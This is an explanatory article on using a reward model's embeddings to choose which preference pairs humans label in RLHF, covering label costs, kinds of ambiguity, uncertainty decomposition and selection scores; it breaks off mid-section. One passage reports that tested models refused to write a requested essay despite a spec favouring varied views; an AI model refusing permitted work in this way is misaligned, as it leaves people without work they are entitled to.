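# Using a model's own representations to choose which ambiguous training examples humans should judge

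## Why human judgment is rationed, and how a model could help ration it

Developers shape the behavior of large language models partly by asking people which of two answers is better and training the models on those judgments. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses many judgments, and careful ones are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use a model to choose which answers people should read.

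Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs of answers and money for 5,000 careful human judgments. An automatic labeller, usually another language model, can judge the remaining 95,000, or the developer can leave them out. Reading is the expensive part of human judgment, so the developer can't have a person read all 100,000 pairs to choose the 5,000, and instead uses a model that can process every pair cheaply. The selection will be only as good as the signal it is based on, which here is the model's own internal encoding of the text.

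Human judgment is rationed because it is expensive. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs under a cent. At ten dollars each, 5,000 human labels cost $50,000 and 100,000 cost $1 million. The AI model could produce 100,000 labels for less than $1,000. Developers may also have to buy human labels more than once. Lambert reports that RLHF works best on answers from the model in training or a close relative, so a developer who moves to a new model family needs new labels, and even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000.

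AI labels are cheap, but their bias is a reason not to use them for everything. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Noise tends to average out over thousands of labels, but a bias repeats in every one of them, and the trained model learns it.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a mixed scheme of this kind. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used a general-purpose language model to label every pair in two public preference datasets, trained a second model on those labels, and used its scores to find labels that looked wrong. People then corrected a selection of them. The resulting labels were about as accurate as full human annotation, with 6–7% of the human effort, which is close to the ratio in the case above. Part of the saving comes from automatically flipping the labels the second model disagrees with most strongly,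 without human review.

### From a pair of answers to a formula

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and an annotator's judgment of which is better. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label doesn't record whether the name, the caution or the extra length decided it. It also doesn't show that the preferred answer is good, since an annotator still picks the better response when both are wrong.

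A reward model is trained on preference pairs to score responses. To build one, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer receives the embedding, the vector of numbers the model uses internally to represent the prompt and response together. Liu and colleagues list embedding lengths of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

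Write φ(x, y) for the embedding of prompt x with response y, and θ for the weights of the final layer. The reward is θᵀφ(x, y): multiply each number in the embedding by its weight and add up the results. For a pair with responses y₁ and y₂, let z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), the difference between the two embeddings. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, then gives

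P(first preferred) = σ(θᵀz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The margin, θᵀz, is the difference between the two responses' predicted rewards. A margin of 0 gives each response a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A margin of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. φ, θ and z keep these meanings from here on.

In a toy example with two-number embeddings, the responses have embeddings (2.0, 0.5) and (1.2, 1.5), so their difference is z = (0.8, −1.0). With weights θ = (1.5, 0.4), the margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator will choose the first response.

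Training works in reverse. The labels are known and θ is not, so the developer searches for the θ that makes the observed choices most probable. This means maximising the sum of log σ(θᵀz) over all labelled pairs, with the winner always placed first in z, which is logistic regression on embedding differences. Bradley and Terry gave each competitor its own strength, whereas a reward model computes the strength from features, so it can score a response that has never been compared with another. For that reason, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, traces modern reward modelling to the regression version that Springall introduced in 1973.

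The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The model therefore learns an ordering of responses, with no fixed reward value that means "good". Each label also gives information about θ only along the direction of its own z. With LLaMA 7B, the developer has 4,096 weights to fit and 5,000 one-bit answers to fit them with. If most of those answers concern the same few kinds of difference, such as length and politeness, the rest of θ is guesswork. This is the basic reason to think the geometry of the embeddings should help determine which pairs people judge.

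The formula is a simplification. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies it to the last layer of a reward model and treats the embedding fed into that layer as fixed. Training usually adjusts the whole network, which changes φ and therefore every z, so examples selected using earlier embeddings may look like odd choices after further training.

### The active-learning loop

Active learning is training in which an algorithm chooses which examples get labelled next. For the 100,000 pairs it could run like this:

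1. The developer draws 500 pairs at random, has people label them, and trains a first reward model.
2. That model computes z and the margin for each of the 99,500 pairs left in the pool, and a rule turns them into one number per pair, the selection score.
3. The software takes the 500 pairs with the highest scores.
4. People label those 500.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2. After nine rounds the budget is gone.

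Selecting one pair per round would put each answer to use soonest, but it would require thousands of retrainings. Annotators therefore receive pairs in batches, which risk filling up with near-duplicates. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford course slides by Truong, describes an alternative without a pool called stream-based selection, where examples arrive one at a time and the algorithm must immediately decide whether to request a label.

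Shen and colleagues point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is. Similarly, if the reward model already gives one response a 99% chance of being preferred, the human answer will probably confirm it and θ will hardly change. The simplest selection score therefore favours pairs with margins near zero.

The standard comparison is random selection. The developer draws 5,000 pairs at random, trains the same model in the same way, and compares the two models on the same held-out test pairs. Random selection is hard to beat because it requires no computation and produces a sample that resembles the pool. The developer can also use the random labels to estimate how often the model is wrong across the whole pool, which would require at least a correction if the pairs had been chosen for being unusual.

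### From newswire headlines to AI oversight

Choosing examples this way is older than language models. In the early 1990s theorists studied "query by committee", which draws two classifiers that both fit the labels so far and requests a new label only where they disagree. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used one classifier and requested labels for the texts whose estimated probability of belonging to a category was closest to 0.5, a method they called uncertainty sampling. Their pool held 319,463 newswire headlines. They started from three positive examples and added four labels a round. With 999 labels, the classifier usually did at least as well as one trained on the whole pool. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

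The 500-fold saving depended heavily on the task, and preference data is unlikely to match it. The most common of the ten categories covered about one headline in 200 and the rarest fewer than one in 1,000, so a random thousand headlines contained perhaps five relevant ones, and sometimes none. In preference data, one of the two responses wins nearly every time, so a random 5,000 pairs already hold plenty of information. Lewis and Gale also warned that their training method used very large samples poorly, which made the small chosen samples look better by comparison.

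Around 2016, researchers concerned with AI safety took up the same idea for a different reason. They were considering agents whose work takes people a long time to judge properly, such as a cleaning robot whose results someone would need hours to inspect. Such an agent might see its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and request the ones it would learn most from. Paul Christiano argued in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital, that human attention should go to the cases most likely to be informative, partly because reducing the human effort needed for feedback would make approaches to controlling AI that require more interaction practical. Christiano's *human in the counterfactual loop* also saves human effort, but it selects cases at random. The system consults a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001% and otherwise predicts what the person would have said.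 Christiano notes that this depends on the system's cooperation.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), then built a working version for video games and simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learned from their choices, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The researchers trained several reward predictors and chose the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. The reward learning succeeded, but when the researchers tested the selection rule separately, they found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

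Such disappointments are common. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, cite several studies in which elaborate selection rules failed to beat random choice. In one, on answering questions about images, eight algorithms all failed because they kept choosing clusters of outliers. In another, examples chosen using one model were poor training data for a model of a different family. Margatina and Aletras suspect that the test conditions are partly to blame, since most researchers simulate active learning by hiding the labels of a finished dataset. They argue that it might do better on real data. They may be right, but simulation also hides a disadvantage of active learning, because it treats every label as equal effort. Examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people, so labeling 5,000 chosen pairs could take considerably more time than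 labeling 5,000 random ones.

### Teaching value and stakes

In all of these comparisons, selection is scored by how much the model learns. One reason to send a pair to a person is that the model would learn a lot from the label. The other is that a wrong label would do damage, and a careful person is less likely than the automatic labeller to get it wrong. People often talk as if a single ranking could serve both purposes.

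*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same linear Bradley–Terry formula but gets its labels from an AI judge. Across a whole pool, the judge's departures from human preference may balance out. Active selection changes the mix of pairs, so the errors may no longer cancel and can push θ in a consistent direction. When that happens, the pairs chosen for their teaching value are also pairs on which a biased label does harm, so a human label there both teaches the model and prevents that harm.

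Often, though, the two purposes favour different pairs. Two short poems about a goldfish might have a margin near zero. If the model has seen few labels on verse, a human verdict might teach it a good deal about taste, but a wrong verdict would do almost no harm. In another pair, a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and one response states ten times the safe dose in tidy, confident prose. A reward model that has learned to favour tidy prose predicts a large margin for that response. A rule that prioritises margins near zero therefore ranks the pair near the bottom of the 100,000. The automatic labeller may well have the same bias, and if so, the wrong label goes into training.

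Lewis and Gale had already noticed a related problem in text retrieval, where the documents most useful to the reader are not always the ones the system learns most from. Their classifier allowed different penalties for different mistakes, but they set the penalties equal in their experiment. Reward modelling makes the same choice by default, because accuracy counts every preference pair equally, however serious a mistake on it would be. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, developers train reward models to predict preferences accurately, but they care about the behaviour of the language model that later trains against the reward.

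The prediction σ(θᵀz) doesn't measure how serious a mistake would be. The embedding may well encode that a prompt is about medicine, but θ uses that information only to predict which response wins. A developer who wants to account for the stakes has to do so separately, for instance by sending every pair about drug doses to a person regardless of its score.

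## Four things that "ambiguous" can mean

When a reward model's margin is near zero, it is tempting to call the pair ambiguous and to expect that people would hesitate over it too. But "ambiguous" can mean at least four things, and a human label does something different in each case:

- the model has not learned the answer;
- people are divided over the answer;
- the request or the rule does not settle the answer;
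- the answer is determinate but hard to check.

Real examples often meet several of these conditions at once. The conditions are still separate, because for each one it is easy to construct an example that meets only that one.

### One example for each condition

Suppose a user asks whether to follow bleach with an ammonia spray when cleaning a bathroom. One response warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and the other offers a cleaning schedule. A reward model trained only on labels for essays and code may predict a tie. Anyone who has read the safety instructions on the bottle would pick the warning, and the guidelines are clear. The model hasn't learned the answer, and one or two human labels would teach it.

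Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, use "task ambiguity" for cases where the training examples leave the intended rule unclear. For example, if a classifier has seen only red squares and blue circles, its labels fit a rule about colour and a rule about shape equally well. They don't determine how it should label a blue square, although the person who wanted the classifier could immediately say which rule they meant. The same problem arises in one of the paper's photograph collections, where 95% of land birds in the training set appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, so the labels give little evidence of whether the bird or the background matters.

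People can also disagree about a question that the model has learned well. Suppose a dog owner asks whether shutting the dog in the bathroom for half an hour is a fair punishment for chewing a shoe. One response explains how to do it calmly, and the other tells the owner not to punish the dog at all. A hundred people asked which response they prefer may split evenly, even if each of them answers quickly and confidently. A model trained on thousands of such votes can correctly predict that half the population prefers each response.

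Whether an example is ambiguous can depend on the instructions. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) draws on a distinction between descriptive labelling, where annotators report their own views, and prescriptive labelling, where they all apply one view. Under descriptive instructions, the dog question divides people even though the task is clear. Under a prescriptive rule against recommending confinement as punishment, the same pair has a correct label.

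Safety datasets contain many examples that divide annotators. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of the prompts labelled by more than one annotator received conflicting safe-or-harmful labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) studied 350 conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. In one, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the reply unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less called it safe.

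Some of the spread comes from error and inconsistency rather than values. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive, when the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. They call this operational failure, and its remedy is better instructions and quality control. People also contradict themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

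Some questions are ambiguous because the rule does not settle them. Suppose a user asks how heat changes the toxicity of a common pesticide and gives no reason. The user could be a farmer worried about a shed fire or someone who intends harm. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of conflict in the model spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under the spec, models should assume best intentions, which favours answering, but they should also restrict risky information, which favours refusing, so a model breaks part of the spec either way.

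The rule would be just as unsettled if annotators all chose the refusal out of caution and the model predicted that refusal with near certainty. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case in which all the OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec also calls for presenting views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion.

Clear words can leave the same gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) notes that "minimize harm" may cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who complains of tiredness and poor concentration. An annotator's preferred reply depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient, which are all reasonable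 principles with no set order of priority.

A better rule can fix this, but more labels under the same rule won't. When He and colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules, a panel of language models applied them more consistently to 5,000 real user scenarios. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated the text coding of 14 political science papers, found that clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among both people and capable models. If the request is incomplete, the user is the one to ask. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone who asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out.

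This condition overlaps with division over values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means choosing whose values it will follow, so the people who rewrite the rule may be as divided as the annotators were.

Finally, two responses summarise a sixty-page manual for a gas heater. The better-written one gives the distance to leave between the heater and the wall as 10 centimetres, but page 41 of the manual gives it as 100. An annotator with two minutes picks the better-written summary, even though the answer is fixed, a rule in favour of accuracy covers it, and everyone who checks page 41 agrees. The model processed the whole manual and may even predict the right label.

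When answers are hard to check, annotators can all vote for the same wrong one, as here, or split in a way that looks like disagreement. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which untrained annotators did no better than chance at telling text by the language model GPT-3 from human text, although each text had a definite author. They also warn that on complex tasks the majority may outvote the real experts.

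*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) distinguishes effort from judgment using the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking whether the firm met the deadline only requires comparing two dates, even if someone has to open many files to find them. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, even when the answer is obvious to any reader.

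With invented numbers, the four examples look like this:

| Example | Model's prediction | Quick vote of ten people | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach and ammonia (not learned) | 50% | 10–0 for the warning | A human label |
| Punishing the dog (people divided) | 50% | 5–5 | Many votes, with the spread kept |
| Heated pesticide (rule unsettled) | 95% for refusing | 10–0 for refusing | A clearer rule, or a question to the user |
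| Heater manual (hard to check) | 95% for the accurate summary | 10–0 for the wrong summary | Time and the manual |

The model makes the same prediction for the bleach and dog examples, although a label would help with only one of them. The vote is unanimous in three of the four rows, and wrong in one of those three. Even together, the two columns don't identify the condition, because the pesticide vote would look the same if the rule had been perfectly clear.

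Developers might ask a language model to sort the examples instead. Rhodes tried a narrower version of this, asking four models which conditions in a rule a fixed check could settle and which needed judgment. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. On conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Some models tended to choose the fixed check and others judgment, and these tendencies changed with the type of text. The four models are much less capable than today's best, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was more likely than any of them to classify a fixed check as sufficient.

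### Measuring the spread

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a set of probabilities is. If option k has probability pₖ, then

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

measured in bits. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two options. With three options the maximum is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

For the entropy of the human vote, pₖ is the share of people who chose option k. *Human-in-the-Loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces some unusually large votes, in which 100 people each judged whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. All 100 agreed that if a man is running a marathon, then a man is running, so the entropy is 0. When the first sentence described an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom and the second was "The woman is sewing," 34 people chose contradiction, 31 neither and 35 follows. The entropy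 is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum. People probably disagreed because nobody had told them how loosely to read "sewing", which is a gap in the rule rather than a clash of values.

Votes this large are rare, and small ones can hide disagreement. If a population splits evenly over a pair, three annotators drawn from it will agree unanimously a quarter of the time, and the measured entropy will be 0. Baan and colleagues note that most language datasets record only one annotation per example, which leaves no spread to measure.

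The entropy of the model's prediction uses the same formula with the model's probabilities. The 69% prediction for the earlier toy pair gives 0.89 bits, a 95% prediction gives 0.29 bits, and a 50% prediction gives 1 bit.

Baan and colleagues show that researchers read such a probability in two ways. They may take 69% as the share of people who would choose the first response, or as the chance that the model's choice is correct. A prediction of 50% could therefore mean that people find both answers plausible or that the model's choice is only a guess, and the entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

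### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A single prediction can't separate those readings, but several models together might. A developer can train the same reward model several times from different random starting points. Where the labels pin down the answer, the resulting models should agree, and where the labels leave it open, they may come apart. For M models with predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄,

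H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, or how many bits of information we expect the label to provide about which model is right.

Researchers usually treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible because the labels themselves vary, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would remove. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes this split as standard in active learning, where researchers often use the mutual information as the score for selecting examples.

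If two models both predict 0.5, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. All of the uncertainty counts as irreducible. If the models instead predict 0.01 and 0.99, the average and the total uncertainty are unchanged, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. That leaves about 0.92 bits of mutual information, which a label could remove by showing which model is wrong.

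Ideally, the dog question produces the first pattern and the bleach question the second. A selection score based on total entropy ranks them equally, while one based on mutual information selects only the bleach question for human judgment. The split does not help with the pesticide rule or the heater manual, because their labels may be perfectly predictable.

### When the models are inadequate

All of this assumes that the models are good enough that any uncertainty they agree on is irreducible. Suppose people like answers of about 200 words, and a reward model's embedding records only length. In half the pairs a 200-word answer beats a 100-word one, and in the other half it beats a 300-word one. Longer answers win half the time, so the best weight on length is zero. The model then predicts 0.5 for every pair, however often the developer retrains it, and the formula gives 1 bit of irreducible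 uncertainty. Adding the square of the length to the embedding would remove nearly all of that uncertainty.

Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point with a straight line fitted to curved data. Some researchers call the leftover error irreducible, because no amount of data would make a straight line fit a curve. Others call it reducible, because a better model would remove it. Researchers also disagree about how to define reducible uncertainty. When only two models remain plausible, one predicting 0 and the other 1, reducible uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by mutual information, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many models are still plausible.

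*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that mutual information is, surprisingly, not largest when the learner knows nothing. If the learner considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible for a yes/no label, its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but only 0.28 bits of that is mutual information, the part that counts as reducible.

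The number of models also limits how much uncertainty can count as reducible. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit is low for a small set of confident models. Suppose the average prediction is 0.01. Two models can then differ at most by predicting 0 and 0.02, and no more than 12% of their total uncertainty can count as reducible. With ten models the limit is 42%, and with a hundred it is 100%, because one model can predict 1 while the rest predict 0. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the reducible share fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose with the number of networks in the set.

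In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) conclude that the two terms only estimate what more data would and wouldn't remove, and that the estimates can be far off. How much uncertainty more data can remove depends on how the model learns and which data the developer goes on to collect. In their experiments, though, selecting training examples by mutual information worked better than selecting them by total entropy. They suggest that mutual information is a better estimate of what the model will learn from the next few labels than of what it would learn from unlimited labels. It is therefore a reasonable way to rank examples for labelling, but much weaker evidence that people would disagree about an example or that nothing more could be learned from it.

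### The argument for routing

A router is the rule that sends each example to a person, to an automatic labeller or to neither. The case for building one on a model's representations rests on four premises:

1. Representation geometry, meaning the distances, directions, clusters and densities among embeddings, measures the model's uncertainty.
2. That uncertainty tracks the ambiguity people would recognise.
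3. Ambiguous examples gain most from human judgment.
4. The examples that the router does not select are safe to leave.

Not every developer needs all four. One who only wants a more accurate reward model can drop the claim about what people recognise, as long as labels on the chosen pairs improve the model more than labels on random pairs would. That claim is essential for finding contested questions. Anyone who hands the other 95,000 pairs to an automatic labeller relies on the last premise.

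The premise about geometry is false if an example's position is a poor predictor of whether the model will get it wrong. A request in a rare dialect might lie far from every labelled example and still get the right prediction. The two heater summaries differ mainly by one zero, so their embeddings might be almost identical, but only one is safe to follow. Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers define reducible uncertainty as distance from the training data. That definition makes the premise true automatically, but the premise then implies nothing about errors. Testing the premise requires a separate measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among retrained models or mistakes on held-out labels.

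A model can be unsure about a pair even when people are unanimous, as with the bleach question. It can also become confident about pairs on which people disagree, if a developer keeps only majority votes. The training data then records a 6–4 split as a plain win, and after enough similar pairs the model predicts a large margin even though four in ten people object. Researchers can check how often each mismatch happens by using datasets that keep several votes per pair.

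Whether ambiguous examples gain most from human judgment depends on the kind of ambiguity. If the model hasn't learned the answer, a label helps directly. If people are evenly divided, a single label depends on who happens to give it, yet it is recorded as the correct answer. If the rule is unsettled, the annotator unknowingly sets it. If the answer is hard to check, a hurried annotator may overrule a model that was right. Developers can address the last three problems by asking for more than a quick label, but the same budget then covers fewer examples. At ten votes per pair, 5,000 judgments cover only 500 pairs. Ambiguous examples are also the wrong ones to prioritize if the largest gains come from examples the model labels confidently but incorrectly.

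The last premise rules out those examples, and it doesn't follow from the other three. A router could find every ambiguous pair in the pool and still leave behind confident errors like the painkiller pair, which the model gets wrong but its selection score marks as clear. If the automatic labeller is wrong on 2% of 95,000 pairs, 1,900 wrong labels enter the training data. Rhodes observes that when a model wrongly classifies a case as needing no judge, nobody escalates it, so a case that needed the safeguard doesn't get it. To estimate the number of such errors, people have to check a random audit sample of the pairs the router did not send them. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 should contain about ten errors.

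## What embeddings can say about an example

A selection score reduces an example to one number, which developers can compute from embeddings in four main ways. They can use the predicted margin, the labels of nearby examples, how much empty space surrounds the example, or how well past labels cover the direction in which two responses differ. These scores often rank the same pool differently because they respond to different kinds of ambiguity.

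### Small margins

The score that favours near-ties can be written as −|θᵀz|. Ranking pairs by the entropy of the prediction gives the same order.

Pairs with a margin of zero all lie on a hyperplane perpendicular to θ. If the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, the hyperplane has 4,095, so the pairs on it may have very little in common. One pair might tie because θ gives almost no weight to the feature that separates the responses, and another because a good feature and a bad one cancel out. Two nearly identical responses also tie, because z is close to zero and so the margin is too, whatever θ is.

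Selecting for small margins therefore can't separate the bleach question from the dog question, and it misses the heated pesticide and the heater manual if the model predicts their labels confidently. Shen and colleagues also tested the opposite score, |θᵀz|, which is highest for the most lopsided predictions and suits a developer looking for high-reward responses. It would rank the painkiller pair near the top of the pool, but it would rank every pair that the model gets right with equal confidence just as high.

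### The labels of nearby examples

The second approach uses labels directly. It takes the k labelled pairs whose embeddings are closest to z and computes the entropy of q, the share in which the first response won. If nine out of ten pairs have the same label, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

Preference pairs need some preparation for this, because swapping the two responses turns the embedding difference z into −z and reverses the label. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) handles this when training a classifier on embedding differences by entering each pair twice, once as the chosen response minus the rejected one with label 1, and once reversed with label 0. Similar differences then end up close together whichever response the annotator saw first.

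The score detects different things depending on whose labels it uses. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings of tweets that five people had each marked as offensive or not. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-Large, on the majority votes and then divided its embedding space into regions. Their method, Mapper, reduces each embedding to a single number and divides the range of these numbers into 40 overlapping intervals. It then clusters the tweets within each interval using their full embeddings, and links clusters that share a tweet. Each set of linked clusters is one region.

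Where annotators had split 3–2, only 31.5% of regions had the same majority label for at least 90% of their tweets, compared with 81.8% where annotators were unanimous. When Rair and colleagues used the model's predicted labels instead, the figures were 98.0% and 99.5%. A developer who used the model's own predictions to measure how mixed the labels were would have found almost no ambiguity in the tweets that people disagreed about most.

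Part of the result with human labels follows from how majority votes work. If the population is evenly divided over a tweet, the majority vote of five people is close to a coin toss, so similar tweets get different labels by chance. Even a collection with only one label per example can therefore contain evidence of disagreement. This evidence is noisy, because five neighbours drawn from an evenly divided topic will all have the same label one time in 16.

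Mixed labels can also mean that the embedding leaves out whatever decides the answer, such as the extra zero in the heater manual. Accurate and inaccurate summaries will then end up close together with opposite labels. Another problem, which Rair and colleagues point out, is that all points in spaces with many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, so "nearest" is less meaningful.

The same calculation works with other kinds of label. If annotators can mark a pair as "the guidelines do not settle this", the score can find regions where many of them did. That would help with examples like the heated pesticide, which no score based on predicted winners can identify.

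### Empty space, and variety within a batch

A developer can calculate distances between embeddings without using the examples' labels. One score is the distance from an example to the nearest labelled one. Another is density, which a developer can estimate from the distance to the kth nearest example in the whole pool, labelled or not, with a longer distance meaning a lower density.

Distance from the labelled data and local density can favour different examples. Suppose the pool contains 3,000 unlabelled questions about tenancy law. Each is far from the labelled data but in a dense region, so labelling one probably helps with the others. A string of random characters is also far from the labelled data, but it has no neighbours, so labelling it helps with nothing else. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, compared a method that covers the whole space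 with one that takes typical members of clusters, and found that only the second was better than random choice for picking the first few hundred examples.

Distance and density can help find examples the model hasn't learned. They don't indicate whether people will disagree about an example, because a question that divides people may be in the densest part of the pool, surrounded by labeled examples.

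The main use of embeddings is to keep a batch varied. Section 2 introduced mutual information, which is high when several trained models disagree about a pair. Each pair gets this score separately, so if one prompt makes the models disagree, every pair with that prompt scores highly and these pairs can fill the batch. Scoring each batch as a whole would avoid this, but the number of possible batches is enormous.

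Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, add a second term that rewards variety. Their method, BAL-PM, selects the pair with the highest value of

I(x, y₁, y₂) + β e(x), where e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d.

I is the mutual information, estimated by training several small networks on top of a frozen language model. D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its kth nearest neighbour among all the prompts. n(x) is the number of already selected prompts within that neighbour's distance of x, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The developer sets β to balance the two terms.

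The e(x) term estimates how much prompt x would add to the entropy of the selected prompts. This entropy measures how widely the prompts spread across the embedding space and does not depend on how people vote. The software computes D(x) once and updates only the counts after each selection, so it can assemble a varied batch without retraining. In the experiments, nearly all the prompts in a BAL-PM batch were distinct, while about 30% of the selections in batches chosen by mutual information alone were repeats.

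The formula divides the count by d, so with an embedding of 4,096 numbers, ten selected neighbours instead of none lower e(x) by less than 0.001. The fixed distance D(x) therefore makes up most of the term, and BAL-PM leans toward isolated prompts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge the risk that nonsense prompts will score highly if the language model scatters them across the space instead of grouping them. The term uses only the prompt, so it doesn't reflect any difference between the two responses.

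### Leverage

The fourth kind of score measures how much information past labels provide about the direction in which a new pair's responses differ. It comes from the curvature of the function that training maximises.

Suppose the model gives the first response probability p of winning. If the annotator chooses it, the label adds log p to the total that training maximises, and otherwise it adds log(1 − p). Differentiating either expression twice with respect to θ gives

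−p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith number in z times the jth. If the total falls steeply as θ moves away from its best value, the labels fix θ precisely, and if it falls gently, many values of θ fit almost equally well. Adding this curvature over all past labels and dropping the minus sign gives the Fisher information,

H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

With enough labels, the inverse matrix H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated θ. The variance of the estimated margin for a new pair is then approximately

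zᵀH⁻¹z,

which is the pair's leverage. Its square root is the standard error of the margin. High leverage means that past labels say little about that kind of difference.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a predicted tie and about 0.01 when the model gives one response a 99% chance. For the same z, a label on the tie therefore adds about 25 times as much information.

The curvature is the same whichever response won, so past labels affect H only through the estimated θ, which determines p. Suppose 500 people have labelled pairs about punishing dogs. If they were divided, the model learns to predict probabilities near 0.5, and H is larger than if they had all agreed. A topic that divides people can therefore look especially well covered. Leverage can identify examples that the model hasn't learned, but not examples where people disagree, the rule is unsettled or the answer is hard to check.

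At the start, H also has no inverse, because 500 labels can cover at most 500 of an embedding's 4,096 dimensions. The usual fix is to add a small constant to each entry on H's diagonal, which amounts to assuming in advance that very large weights are unlikely. In directions without any labels, leverage then depends only on how far apart the two embeddings are, so the pairs that are farthest apart rank first, even if they differ in something trivial.

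### Two ways to combine margin and leverage

D-optimal selection chooses the pairs that make the determinant of H as large as possible. The set of plausible values for θ forms an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume is proportional to 1/√det H, so a larger determinant leaves fewer plausible values. For one new pair,

det(H + p(1 − p) zzᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z).

The best single pair is the one with the highest Fisher-weighted gain, p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z. The gain is large when leverage is high and p is not too close to 0 or 1. If the uncertainty about θ is roughly Gaussian and fairly small, the gain is approximately proportional to the mutual information, so it ranks pairs in much the same way without requiring several trained models.

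This method also spreads out a batch, because each label reduces the leverage of similar pairs. Choosing the best 500 from a pool of 99,500 is too hard to do exactly, so Shen and colleagues start with every candidate included, calculate how quickly the determinant would fall as each one's weight is reduced, and take those for which it would fall fastest. This is fast, but identical pairs always get the same score, so the batch loses some variety. One version of their rule counts only the information in the new batch. A "past-aware" version, used in the four-pair example below, also counts the information from earlier labels.

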